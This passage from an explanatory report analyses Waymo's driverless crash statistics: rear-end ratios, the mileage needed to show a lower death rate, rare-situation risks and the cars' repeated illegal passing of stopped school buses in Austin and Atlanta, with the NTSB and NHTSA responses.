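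The federal fields cannot confirm turn-across-path crashes in the same way, because they record where the vehicles touched but not which way they were heading. The difference would disappear only if the model had missed more than half of these crashes. As an extreme test, Jang also counted every collision with another motor vehicle in which either vehicle was turning left or making a U-turn. The automated vehicles' share was 0.57 to 0.76 times the human share in the five unweighted comparisons, but 1.24 times the human share once the human crashes were reweighted. The turning result therefore still depends partly on whether the model classified the accounts correctly.

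One kind of crash can make up a smaller share of the total without becoming less frequent. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 20 of them while turning. A fleet with 100 crashes over the same distance, 10 while turning, has half as many turning crashes as human drivers. A fleet with 200 crashes over that distance, 20 while turning, has the same 10% share, but just as many turning crashes as human drivers and many more of other kinds. Waymo's mileage rules out the second case for Waymo, but not for the other operators.

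The study also has limited data on driverless cars from operators other than Waymo, even though it includes 2,450 crashes. Waymo accounts for 79% of the 576 driverless crashes in the comparison. Under the stricter definition of driverless, it accounts for all but one of 456 crashes, because Cruise listed its driverless cars as having a remote operator.

### Who runs into whom

Jang also used a method called quasi-induced exposure, which estimates how often a group of drivers hits others without data on how far they drove. It assumes that drivers get hit from behind more or less by chance, so the number of times this happens to a group can stand in for its mileage. Suppose other drivers hit a fleet's cars from behind 50 times, and the fleet's cars run into the vehicle ahead 6 times. The ratio of striking to being struck is 6 ÷ 50 = 0.12. If the fleet drove twice as far, both counts should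 roughly double and the ratio would stay the same. For human drivers as a whole the ratio is 1, since each rear-end crash between two of them adds one striking car and one struck car.

Jang found that in rear-end crashes involving an injury, an airbag deployment or a tow, automated vehicles ran into the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times that another vehicle ran into them, a ratio of 0.121 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). Other definitions of a reportable crash gave ratios between 0.077 and 0.150. Excluding Waymo, the ratio was 0.143, with a wide interval of 0 to 0.45 that was still well below 1.

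The method is inaccurate if automated vehicles make rear-end crashes more likely, for instance by braking abruptly. Suppose the fleet in the example was hit 50 times over a distance in which ordinary drivers would have been hit 25 times. Using 50 would overstate the fleet's mileage, and the correct ratio would be 6 ÷ 25 = 0.24.

Jang looked for this bias by comparing how the vehicles were moving at impact. In sideswipes, the automated vehicle was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles in the same position. In rear-end crashes, the automated vehicle was stationary less often, 52% of the time compared with 65%, and Jang concluded that the data did not show the bias there. This is weak evidence that the bias is absent, because a car that brakes too hard may well get hit while it is still slowing down, and a count of stationary cars would not include it.

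Comparing crashes per mile is a better test. In the IIHS study of police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues found that, per mile, Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did and were rear-ended 40% less often. If Waymo's braking were causing many extra crashes, other vehicles would probably have rear-ended its cars more often. The ratio of the two relative rates is 0.09 ÷ 0.60 = 0.15, close to Jang's result. But the direct per-mile comparison is 0.09, so quasi-induced exposure makes Waymo's cars look slightly worse than they are.

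Waymo's more recent injury figures are less favourable. Human drivers would have been in the struck car in roughly 85 of the 169 expected front-to-rear crashes. If Jang's ratio holds for Waymo's 88 crashes, its cars were struck in about 78, which is hardly fewer. The true gap may be even smaller, since some of the struck cars had nobody inside to injure. Neither comparison shows drivers hitting Waymo's cars more often than they hit each other. Some of those crashes could still have started with an unnecessary stop, most likely those in which the Waymo car was moving or yielding rather than waiting at a red light.

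The pattern goes back to the early days of testing. *Examining accident reports involving autonomous vehicles in California* (Favarò, Nader and colleagues, 2017) analysed reports from September 2014 to March 2017. Jang notes that in most of the crashes another driver rear-ended the automated vehicle, usually when it was stopped or nearly stopped.

### An older warning about turns and twilight

One earlier study seems to contradict the finding on turns. In *A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents*, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024) matched each of 548 automated-vehicle crashes in California with five human crashes at the same or a similar location, on the same type of road, and at a similar time of day and day of the week. In their statistical model, the odds that a crash had happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for automated vehicles (95% interval: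 2.55 to 10.79), and the odds that the vehicle had been turning were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78). The odds of a rear-end crash were less than half as high.

Both groups in this study had crashed, whereas a medical case-control study compares people who have a disease with people who don't. The odds ratios therefore describe how the crashes differed, and they cannot show how risky it is for an automated vehicle to drive a mile at dusk. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 20 crashes at dusk and 180 at other times, while a fleet has 10 at dusk and 18 at other times. The odds ratio for dusk is (10 ÷ 18) ÷ (20 ÷ 180) = 5, even though the fleet has half as many dusk crashes as the human drivers, because it has only a tenth as many crashes at other times.

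Another weakness of the dusk result is that matching crashes by time of day removes most of the difference in light between the two groups, so the estimate depends largely on the season and on how the light was recorded. Waymo's published rates cannot confirm or refute the result, because Waymo does not adjust them for time of day.

The two studies also classify turning crashes differently. Abdel-Aty and Ding recorded what the vehicle was doing before the crash, while Jang recorded how the vehicles collided. If a car hesitates halfway through a right turn and the driver behind hits it, the crash counts as a turning crash under the first method and a rear-end crash under the second. Both results could be true if automated vehicles turned so cautiously that they rarely cut across oncoming traffic but often surprised the driver behind. Abdel-Aty and Ding suggest that excessive caution at intersections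 may lead to rear-end crashes and sideswipes.

The study's data are also older and include test vehicles that a human was sometimes driving. A person was controlling the automated vehicle in 72% of the crashes where it rear-ended a human-driven one. The California reports ran only to June 2023, when Waymo had driven a small fraction of its present driverless mileage. The study gives reason to look closely at turning and at driving in twilight, but it is poor evidence of how today's driverless cars handle them.

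### What crash types and written accounts leave out

Crash types describe how vehicles collided, but not what the automated vehicle misunderstood. Suppose a fleet's software misreads the hand signals of people directing traffic. One car stops abruptly and is hit from behind, another swerves into a van beside it, and a third rolls forward and collides with cross traffic. Waymo's table would add one crash each to the front-to-rear, lateral and intersection counts, without showing that the three had the same cause. If a fourth car made the same mistake but didn't crash, the table would not include it.

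The written account of each crash could supply the missing explanation, but the operators write these accounts and often leave out basic facts. Jang compared the accounts with the boxes that the companies had filled in on the same reports. The accounts omitted the injury in at least 18 of 241 crashes with a recorded injury (7.5%), the airbag deployment in at least 20 of 112 crashes with a recorded deployment (17.9%), and the police in at least 237 of 512 crashes for which the company had named a police agency (46.3%). The true numbers may be higher, because Jang looked for omissions only among crashes that the language model had judged too minor to report to police. The companies did disclose these facts to the regulator, but anyone who reads only the accounts will think some crashes were milder than they were.

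Teoh and colleagues read every account themselves, a method they call unsustainable as fleets grow. A language model can process thousands of accounts, but its answers are less consistent. When Jang added or removed details that should have made no difference, the model's answer on whether the crash was reportable changed in about 18% of cases.

The model also tended to classify the automated vehicle as the one that was hit. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang had instructed it to ignore fault and attributes the error to how operators frame their accounts. Teoh and colleagues found a 91% reduction in rear-ending other vehicles, but that figure depends on human readers not having been misled by any such framing. Jang's ratio of 0.121 avoids the problem because it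 uses the recorded points of contact, although the companies report those too.

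## What a low crash rate can and cannot establish

Even if researchers counted and classified every crash correctly, they could answer only some questions about a fleet's safety from its crash rate. Waymo has driven far enough to rule out luck as the explanation for its low injury rate, but not far enough to do the same for deaths. Even over a much longer record, the cars could handle a rare situation badly without noticeably raising the overall crash rate. Waymo says its crash comparison isn't meant to establish what level of safety is reasonable. It uses its safety case for that, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

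### Deaths

Deaths are so rare per mile that a fleet could drive tens of millions of miles without one and still be more dangerous than human drivers. The Poisson distribution shows how far it would have to go. If a fleet averages λ deaths per mile, its chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−λ*n*). To rule out a death rate of λ or more with 95% confidence, a fleet must go so far without a death that a fleet with that rate would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same. Setting e^(−λ*n*) equal to 0.05 gives:

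*n* = −ln(0.05) ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

The fleet therefore needs to drive about three times the average distance human drivers cover per death. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. Aerospace engineers had published similar calculations long before, as Ladkin (2025) pointed out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*.

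Kalra and Paddock estimated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars' safety by test-driving them before release. Waymo, whose fleet is now much larger, had reported 170.7 million rider-only miles by December 2025 and 271.3 million by June 2026. At that pace, it would have passed 275 million within days. But it covered most of that distance while running a public taxi service, so the evidence about deaths is arriving after release, as Kalra and Paddock expected.

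The 275 million figure also assumes that nobody dies, and at least three people have died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. In January 2025, a speeding car rear-ended a Waymo stopped at a red light in San Francisco. One person died in the six-car pile-up, according to a summary on SegmentFault, a site for software developers. Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker* calls it the first fatal crash of a truly driverless vehicle. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 had a safety driver.

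The second death was also in Tempe, in September 2025. A motorcyclist hit the rear corner of a Waymo that was slowing for a right turn and yielding to a pedestrian, according to Waymo's report to the federal regulator, which appears in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*. Another car then struck the fallen rider and fled, according to a Waymo statement in Boing Boing's *Waymo autonomous vehicle involved in fatal accident in Tempe Arizona* (2025). The third death was in August 2026, when an SUV hit a pedestrian and threw them into a Waymo (Ardary, 2026, *Dallas pedestrian dies after being struck by SUV, thrown into Waymo*).

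The count could rise because a crash in Phoenix in November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries. A speeding car hit a stopped Waymo, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis stopped at an intersection*. Other road users appear to have started all of these crashes, but the human benchmark also includes such crashes.

Each death increases the distance a fleet must drive to pass the test. The table uses exact Poisson limits and the RAND study's benchmark.

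| Deaths so far | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 580 million |
| 3 | 710 million |
| 5 | 965 million |
| 10 | 1,555 million |

Waymo's 271.3 million miles include the San Francisco and Tempe deaths, but that figure doesn't cover Dallas. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance, and a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer 43% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for Waymo's death rate runs from 92% below the human rate to more than twice that rate. With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to show that its death rate is lower than that of human drivers.

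The 95% reduction in serious-injury crashes doesn't establish how much Waymo reduces deaths. Waymo's count of three such crashes includes fatal ones, so two of the three are probably the San Francisco and Tempe crashes. The reduction in deaths alone could be much smaller than 95%.

The benchmark is uncertain too. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, the distance needed without a death drops from 275 million miles to 250 million, and Waymo has already driven more than 250 million. Neither national rate fits Waymo's driving well, because both include freeways, country roads and motorcyclists, who die at about 20 times the average rate per mile. Risk also varies between cities. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 0.10 serious-injury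 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.39 in San Francisco.

Scanlon and colleagues, who work at Waymo, add that a national death rate counts people killed rather than vehicles involved in fatal crashes. Comparing a fleet with that rate can make the fleet look worse than it is, as can using a benchmark that counts crashes instead of crashed vehicles.

A fleet also needs more miles to show that it is safer than human drivers when the difference is small. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with 20% fewer deaths would need 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of showing a statistically significant difference, and 11 billion for an 80% chance. A fleet with 5% fewer deaths would need 215 billion. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so an 80% chance of detecting a 20% improvement in injuries would take only 161 million miles.

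Larger improvements in the death rate can be shown with far fewer miles. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticised the RAND study and similar ones by Mobileye and Volvo for using the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. With the exact Poisson limits in the table, a fleet with a death rate 80% lower than that of human drivers would have an 87% chance of passing the test at 580 million miles. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would reach that distance around the end of 2027.

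Waymo says it has not driven enough miles to compare its rate of fatal crashes with that of human drivers. It has published human benchmarks for fatal crashes and plans to use them once its calculations show that it could detect a difference. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman argued that the company's publicity still led people to believe it was already saving lives, when it had driven only about 25 to 30 million miles. He thought it would take about a billion miles to find out whether it was, since even an acceptably safe fleet is unlikely to drive 300 million miles without a death.

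Waymo also has an indirect argument, which is that its cars are designed not to speed and cannot get drunk or distracted, so they should avoid some of the main causes of fatal crashes. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but mainly from crashes the cars would otherwise have caused. The three deaths so far suggest that the remaining risk comes largely from other people's driving.

### Rare situations within a total

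A fleet's overall crash rate, *R*, is a sum over all the kinds of situation its cars meet:

*R* = *e*₁*r*₁ + *e*₂*r*₂ + *e*₃*r*₃ + …

For each situation, *e* is the number of times the cars meet it per million miles, and *r* is the chance that an encounter ends in an injury crash. If the cars seldom meet a situation, they can handle it very badly without much effect on *R*.

Suppose that a fleet's cars illegally pass stopped school buses 30 times, and that each pass has a 1% chance of striking and injuring a child. The passes would add 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 expected injury crashes. That would raise Waymo's total of about 183 by less than 0.2%, while chance alone typically moves a count of that size by 13 or 14. There is also a 74% chance that none of the passes would hit a child, leaving the total unchanged.

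More driving would not make the failure noticeable in the crash count. If the fleet drove ten times as far and kept illegally passing buses at the same rate, the passes would be expected to cause 3 injuries in a total of about 1,830, the same tiny share as before. Chance alone typically changes a total that size by 43. Over the original distance, the cars would have to pass 2,700 buses illegally to add 27 crashes to the 183, which is about twice the typical variation. Even then, the fleet would have 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

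Looking only at pedestrian crashes doesn't help much. Waymo's cars had 7 that caused an injury, compared with 93 expected from human drivers, and another 0.3 would be impossible to notice. Human drivers would probably have struck so few children near school buses over the same distance that narrowing the category to those crashes would leave almost nothing to compare.

Checking many narrow categories also produces false alarms. If an analyst tested 100 situations in which a fleet was no different from human drivers, about five would show a "significant" difference by chance. Scanlon and colleagues warn that a company could wait until a favourable result became significant and publish only that result. They recommend that researchers publish their benchmarks and choose the study period before they see the results.

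Waymo argues that its cars' low crash rates show they can handle many of the challenging situations that human drivers face. Its cars drive millions of miles a week, so they regularly encounter pedestrians who step out from behind parked vehicles and drivers who run red lights. The argument is sound for those situations, because a car that handled them badly would soon have many crashes. It doesn't work for rare situations or for mistakes that seldom lead to a crash.

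The crash total limits how much harm a hidden failure can have done so far. The fleet has had about 183 injury crashes of all kinds, so no single fault can have caused more than that, and the real limit is much lower because most of the crashes have other explanations. But the limit applies only to past driving. If the fleet starts driving in an area where children board buses every morning, its cars will encounter the dangerous situation more often, and the expected number of injuries will rise even if the software stays the same.

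### Earlier software and other cities

A crash rate describes a fleet's past driving, but regulators and passengers want to know how it will drive in the future. Last year's record is a reasonable guide for human drivers because the population changes slowly. A driverless fleet can change overnight, and Koopman points out that any software update, equipment change or expansion of the service area can make past data less useful for prediction.

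A combined crash rate can hide a large change over time, as Waymo's figures show. In its first 71.1 million miles, the fleet had 34 crashes in which an airbag deployed, or 0.48 per million miles. In the next 200.2 million, it had 46, or 0.23 per million. The human benchmark barely changed, so easier streets are an unlikely explanation, and a fall this large would rarely happen by chance. If Waymo counted these crashes the same way throughout, its later driving was about twice as safe by this measure. The combined rate of 0.29 makes the recent driving look worse than it was, and a combined rate could also hide a decline in safety.

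Suppose a faulty release doubled Waymo's injury-crash rate for 10 million miles. At the usual rate of 0.67 per million miles, the fleet would have had about 7 injury crashes over that distance, so the fault would add about 7 to the overall total of 183, too few to stand out. A standard one-sided test on those 10 million miles alone would detect the doubling about 70% of the time, and at its early-2026 pace the fleet covers that distance in less than three weeks. The test would be useless for serious injuries, because Waymo averages only about one such crash every 90 million miles. Outsiders cannot run the test on a particular release, because Waymo publishes its mileage by place but not by software version.

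Waymo gives two reasons for combining data from its releases. Dividing the miles into smaller groups makes real differences harder to detect, and safety researchers often combine data from different products, as IIHS does when it studies automatic emergency braking across several manufacturers. More than a third of the miles date from the first half of 2026, so recent driving already counts for a lot in the total. Combining data is a sensible way to find out how well a technology has worked on average, but it is less helpful for deciding whether the next version is safe.

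Waymo's other reason is that it approves new software by testing each candidate release against its own acceptance criteria, and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether that process works. On this view, the 271.3 million miles are evidence about how the company chooses releases as well as about the cars. Koopman accepted a version of this argument on the podcast, saying that a record with dozens of mishaps over many software changes might reflect how well a company controls those changes. But a process that usually works can still approve a bad release, and the public has to rely on Waymo's own account of how close any release came to failing.

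Moving to a new city changes the mix of situations a car encounters, even if the software stays the same. Scanlon and colleagues describe a driverless fleet in San Francisco that first drove in areas where human drivers crashed less than the county average. After the commercial service opened, the fleet drove more in dense areas, and the human crash rate on its new mix of streets was over 30% above the county average. A new city can also bring weather that the fleet has rarely driven in. The cities in Waymo's comparison get no appreciable snow, so its record contains almost no evidence about driving in it.

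Insurers face the same problem when they price coverage for a fleet entering a new city. Jang's insurance study, which weighted each city's record against the combined record, also treats each software release as a point where the risk changes abruptly. In Jang's model, the logarithm of a fleet's claim rate is the sum of an overall average, the effects of measurable road features, and separate adjustments for the city, the software version, and the combination of the two. The last adjustment allows for software that works well on Phoenix's streets but badly at San Francisco's denser intersections.

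In a simplified version of the model, the weight given to a city's own record is:

*Z* = *k*τ² ÷ (*k*τ² + 1)

Here *k* is the number of crashes in the city and τ measures how much cities tend to differ. Suppose a fleet with an average of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles enters a new city and has 2 in its first million. If τ is 0.5, *Z*, the weight given to the city's own record, is 0.5 ÷ 1.5, or one-third, and the estimate for the city is about 0.96 per million miles. If the city had 20 crashes in 10 million miles, *Z* would be 0.83 and the estimate would rise to about 1.67.

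Jang found that this kind of partial weighting predicted crashes much better than treating each city separately. The full model also gives more weight to similar places, even if they are far apart, because downtown Phoenix may be more like downtown Austin than like its own suburbs. Jang calculated that this refinement would show a detectable benefit only after a fleet had operated in about twelve cities, and the study had data from four.

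Partial weighting works well for modest differences, but it can underestimate the chance of a serious new fault. The model assumes that cities and releases vary around an average in a bell curve. If τ is 0.5, the chance that a release makes the cars ten times as dangerous is only a few in a million under the model. A single programming error might well make them that dangerous in a particular situation, so insurers and regulators still need to test the release itself.

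### Incidents without a denominator

Lists of incidents can make self-driving cars seem more dangerous than their crash rate suggests. The newsletter Understanding AI describes a crash in which an SUV tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and collided with a pickup truck. The pickup broke through a steel railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. This was one of 78 serious crashes in the newsletter's seven-month review. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that time, so the rate was less than 0.8 serious crashes per million miles.

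For a failure such as passing a stopped school bus, miles are a poor denominator because most miles contain no school bus. The useful figure is the chance of failure per encounter:

failure rate = recorded failures ÷ (detection probability × encounters)

Suppose cameras record a fleet's cars illegally passing 30 stopped buses, and only half the buses have cameras. The true number of illegal passes is probably about 60. The failure rate would then be 1% if the cars met 6,000 stopped buses and 0.1% if they met 60,000, and the list of 30 incidents doesn't show which is right. The operator could count the encounters from its sensor records, but federal rules do not require it to publish them.

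The probability that an incident is detected is hard to estimate and differs between robotaxis and other cars, so a list of incidents partly reflects which incidents people saw and reported. Bystanders are more likely to film a robotaxi doing something strange than an ordinary car doing the same thing, and journalists are more likely to report it. But a robotaxi's mistake on an empty street at three in the morning may appear only in the operator's records.

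Comparing the fleet with human drivers requires the same information about both. If the same bus cameras record everyone, the detection probability should be about equal for both groups and cancel out. Suppose the cameras record 30 illegal passes by the fleet and 6,000 by human drivers. If the fleet accounts for 1 in 400 of the vehicles that meet stopped buses, its cars fail about twice as often as human drivers. If it accounts for 1 in 100, they fail about half as often.

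Even a fair comparison of this kind applies only to the situation it measures. People tend to investigate situations where robotaxis have already failed, so a collection of such comparisons would make the cars look worse than they are overall. Similarly, a study of driving after midnight on New Year's Eve would make human drivers look worse than usual.

A few incidents can be informative when there were few chances for them to happen. On the Center for Auto Safety podcast, Koopman described two Waymo cars that hit the same pickup on the same day while a truck was towing it at an unusual angle. The tow truck could have met only a few Waymos on one trip, so two collisions suggest that the cars were likely to fail whenever they met a vehicle towed that way. The collisions don't show how often Waymos meet such vehicles, or how the cars compare with human drivers on the rest of their journeys.

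## Waymo vehicles and stopped school buses

When a school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. Blad (2026), in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, notes that every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for the bus on a two-lane road with no median. Waymo's cars have repeatedly driven past stopped buses in Austin and Atlanta. None of the known violations caused a collision, so the crash rate doesn't include them.

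Most of the evidence comes from Austin, where the school district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. In cities without such cameras, Waymo vehicles could illegally pass stopped school buses without anyone recording it.

### From the first reports to the recall

On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street beside a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA learned of this from a media report and opened an inquiry on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) argues that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had very probably done the same thing before.

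Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* describes 19 videos from the Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD). The first is from 19 August, the opening day of the school year, and the last is from 14 November.

Waymo's engineers found a software fault in October, according to the company's recall filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a fix before its next scheduled update, and installed the new software across the fleet between 5 and 17 November.

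Waymo told the district in a letter on 5 November that updates were in place. The district's lawyers replied on 20 November that five of the 19 violations had happened after that letter (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). In one, a Waymo drove past a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

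Those five violations all happened before Waymo had finished installing the fix, so they do not prove that it failed. A violation on 1 December is better evidence, because by then every car had the new software and the bus had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*.

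Waymo filed its recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. The recall put on the federal record a software fix that the cars had already received in the November update, so it changed nothing on the road. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* counts this fix twice, listing the update and the recall as two failed fixes.

Waymo seems to have made a second attempt to fix the problem. In early December, the district lent it seven buses from different manufacturers and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two Waymo cars. Waymo updated its software again a couple of weeks later, according to School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses*, but the violations continued. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

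### The violation of 12 January 2026

The NTSB opened its investigation in January and has published a detailed account of one violation. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both of its stop arms were out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no median. An empty Waymo was heading east. NTSB gives this sequence:

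1. The Waymo stopped for the bus, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three human drivers passed the bus in the other westbound lane.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance a question: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth human driver passed the bus, heading east.
5. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the human driver behind it followed.

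Six vehicles passed the bus in all, five of them driven by people.

The assistant's answer was wrong, but the system had other weaknesses. The software correctly stopped the car but then could not determine, in clear weather and daylight, whether the bus's signals were active. Waymo had also designed the system so that one wrong answer was enough to send the car past the bus. Waymo operates the whole system, so it is responsible for the failure whichever part investigators blame.

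School Bus Fleet's headline, *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), goes further than the evidence, because the NTSB has not determined a probable cause. Its preliminary account doesn't explain why the assistant said no, what the assistant could see, or how much time the assistant had to answer. Shepardson (2026) wrote in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that the passing vehicles prompted the Waymo's question. That may be right, but the NTSB gives only the order of events.

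### After the fix

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports that the district had counted 25 violations by 10 February and that the NTSB later added one from 25 March to its investigation. At least seven violations in Austin therefore happened after the whole fleet had the November software.

The violations became less frequent. Austin's cameras recorded 19 in the 13 weeks before Waymo finished installing the fix, or about 1.5 a week, and at least 7 in the next 18 weeks, or about 0.4 a week. School holidays explain part of the drop, but probably not all of it. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. In *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), Bot Mutiny says it could not check this claim.

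On 6 November 2026, NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query, its procedure for checking whether an earlier recall worked. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that the query covers 2,895 vehicles, about three-quarters of those Waymo owns. NHTSA says most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. It has not found the fix inadequate, but it can demand a new or wider recall at the end of a query.

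The fact that most violations came after the fix may be less serious than it sounds, because the period after the fix was much longer. If a fleet had 20 violations in the 13 weeks before a fix and 30 in the 50 weeks after it, 60% would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate fell from about 1.5 to 0.6.

But the statement also suggests the public record is far from complete. If NHTSA counted all 19 of Austin's earlier violations, it must know of at least 20 later ones, and Austin's published total includes only about seven of those. The rest would have to come from other cities or Waymo's own records. NHTSA is keeping its total confidential, and its summary lists only eight Austin citations, so outsiders cannot tell exactly what it counted.

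The NTSB was still investigating in November 2026. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the agency's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would mean publication in 2027 or early 2028.

### What went wrong

Waymo attributes the problem to a feature meant to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and it reached most of the fleet in mid-September. With this software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the way. The fix made cars prioritize staying stopped for the bus's signals over clearing the way.

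This account cannot explain every case, although it is specific about the release and the mechanism, and the drop in violations after November fits it. In the filing NHTSA published, Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin had recorded 19 violations by then, so at least seven need another explanation. Atlanta's schools told Blad they had recorded nine since May 2025, which suggests some happened before the August release.

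Koopman adds that Waymo's explanation doesn't match the videos. Waymo described cars that were stopped or stopping for a bus and then set off too early, but in many of the videos the car does not visibly stop or even slow down. The district's transportation director, Kris Hafezizadeh, also told School Transportation News that some of the cars never stopped. Koopman also objects that a bus with its door open and its arm out isn't about to move, so a car has no reason to make room for it.

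The January violation points to a separate fault. The car sent a remote assistant a question about whether the bus's signals were active. It wasn't trying to get out of the way, so a fix to the blocking feature would not have helped. Waymo has since been working with the district to collect data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that its engineers also suspect a problem with recognising them. NHTSA had asked Waymo about the role of remote assistance around school buses on 3 December, more than a month before the assistant's mistake.

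Koopman and Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, have suggested that a deeper cause is a change from a modular system to an end-to-end one. Modular systems, the older design, have separate components that detect objects, classify them and apply explicit rules. In an end-to-end system, engineers train a single model to turn sensor data into driving decisions, largely from examples of human driving. The Verge's *Why Waymo is having a hard time stopping for school buses* (2026) quotes Cummings as saying that the violations have "all the hallmarks of problems when you change architecture".

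A system that learns from examples could plausibly struggle with stopped school buses. A stop sign on a bus means something different from one on a pole, and cars meet it much less often, so the system has fewer examples to learn from. If the behaviour is spread across a large network, engineers also cannot fix it by correcting one rule. Koopman had predicted that end-to-end learning would improve ordinary driving but make problems in rare situations harder to fix.

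Waymo has moved toward end-to-end training. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that the company has disclosed that a foundation model trained end to end controls its commercial cars. But Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) presents the model as an improvement on both purely end-to-end and modular designs, and in Yoshida's *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*, a spokesperson says that pure end-to-end models "aren't enough".

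The architecture theory is still conjecture, because nobody outside Waymo has shown when the fleet changed architectures, whether the August release was part of that change, or whether it caused any violations. A new prediction method could be part of a redesign or an ordinary update. Koopman told Yoshida in autumn 2025 that he had "no idea" whether Waymo had switched, and he later warned against anticipating the NTSB's finding. The remote assistant's error and the violations after the fix are established. Waymo's account of the blocking fault is credible for the 12 citations it covers, though no outside body has confirmed it.

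### The comparison with human drivers

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, in far greater numbers. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) questioned whether Waymo was being judged fairly, since about 9,000 Georgians pass stopped school buses every day and Atlanta's schools had then reported six violations by Waymo. Austin ISD's police had issued more than 7,000 citations by mid-January 2026, of which 24 were for Waymo's cars, about one in 290. These totals alone are not very informative, because there are vastly more human drivers than robotaxis.

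Koopman compared violations per vehicle. Waymo had about 200 cars in Austin and 24 violations, or about 12 per 100 cars. Koopman's rough estimate for human drivers was 1 per 100, so Waymo's rate was about 12 times theirs. An article in School Transportation News put Waymo's rate at 65 times that of other vehicles, based on 8,000 violations, 25 of them by Waymo. It assumed there were just over 100 Waymo cars and 2.1 million other vehicles in greater Austin. That ratio is almost certainly too high, because many vehicles in greater Austin seldom drive where the district's buses run.

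Both calculations count violations per vehicle, but a robotaxi drives much more than a private car. NHTSA's October 2025 figures of two million miles a week for about 2,000 vehicles work out to about 1,000 miles a week per Waymo. If an ordinary car covers 12,000 miles a year, it averages about 230 a week. Waymo's 200 cars would then have driven as much as about 870 ordinary cars, so their 24 violations amount to about 2.8 for every 100 ordinary cars' worth of driving. If Koopman's fleet sizes are right, Waymo's cars broke the rule about three times as often per mile as human drivers.

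The rate for human drivers also depends on who is counting. A national survey in which bus drivers record illegal passes for one day suggests about 42 million a year. Americans drive 3.2 trillion miles a year, so that is about 13 illegal passes per million miles, more than twice Waymo's rate in Austin. But the survey includes every pass that bus drivers notice, while Waymo's rate includes only violations that police have confirmed on video. Austin's own figures allow a fairer comparison because the same cameras record human drivers and Waymo vehicles.

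| Basis | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per 100 cars, Koopman's fleet sizes | 12 | 1 | 12 times |
| Per 100 cars, School Transportation News' fleet sizes | 25 | 0.4 | 65 times |
| Per million miles, Koopman's fleet sizes | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3 times |
| Per million miles, School Transportation News' fleet sizes | 10 | 0.7 | 15 times |
| Per million miles, human rate from the national survey | 5.7 | 13 | 0.4 times |
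| Per stopped bus met | not public | not known | not known |

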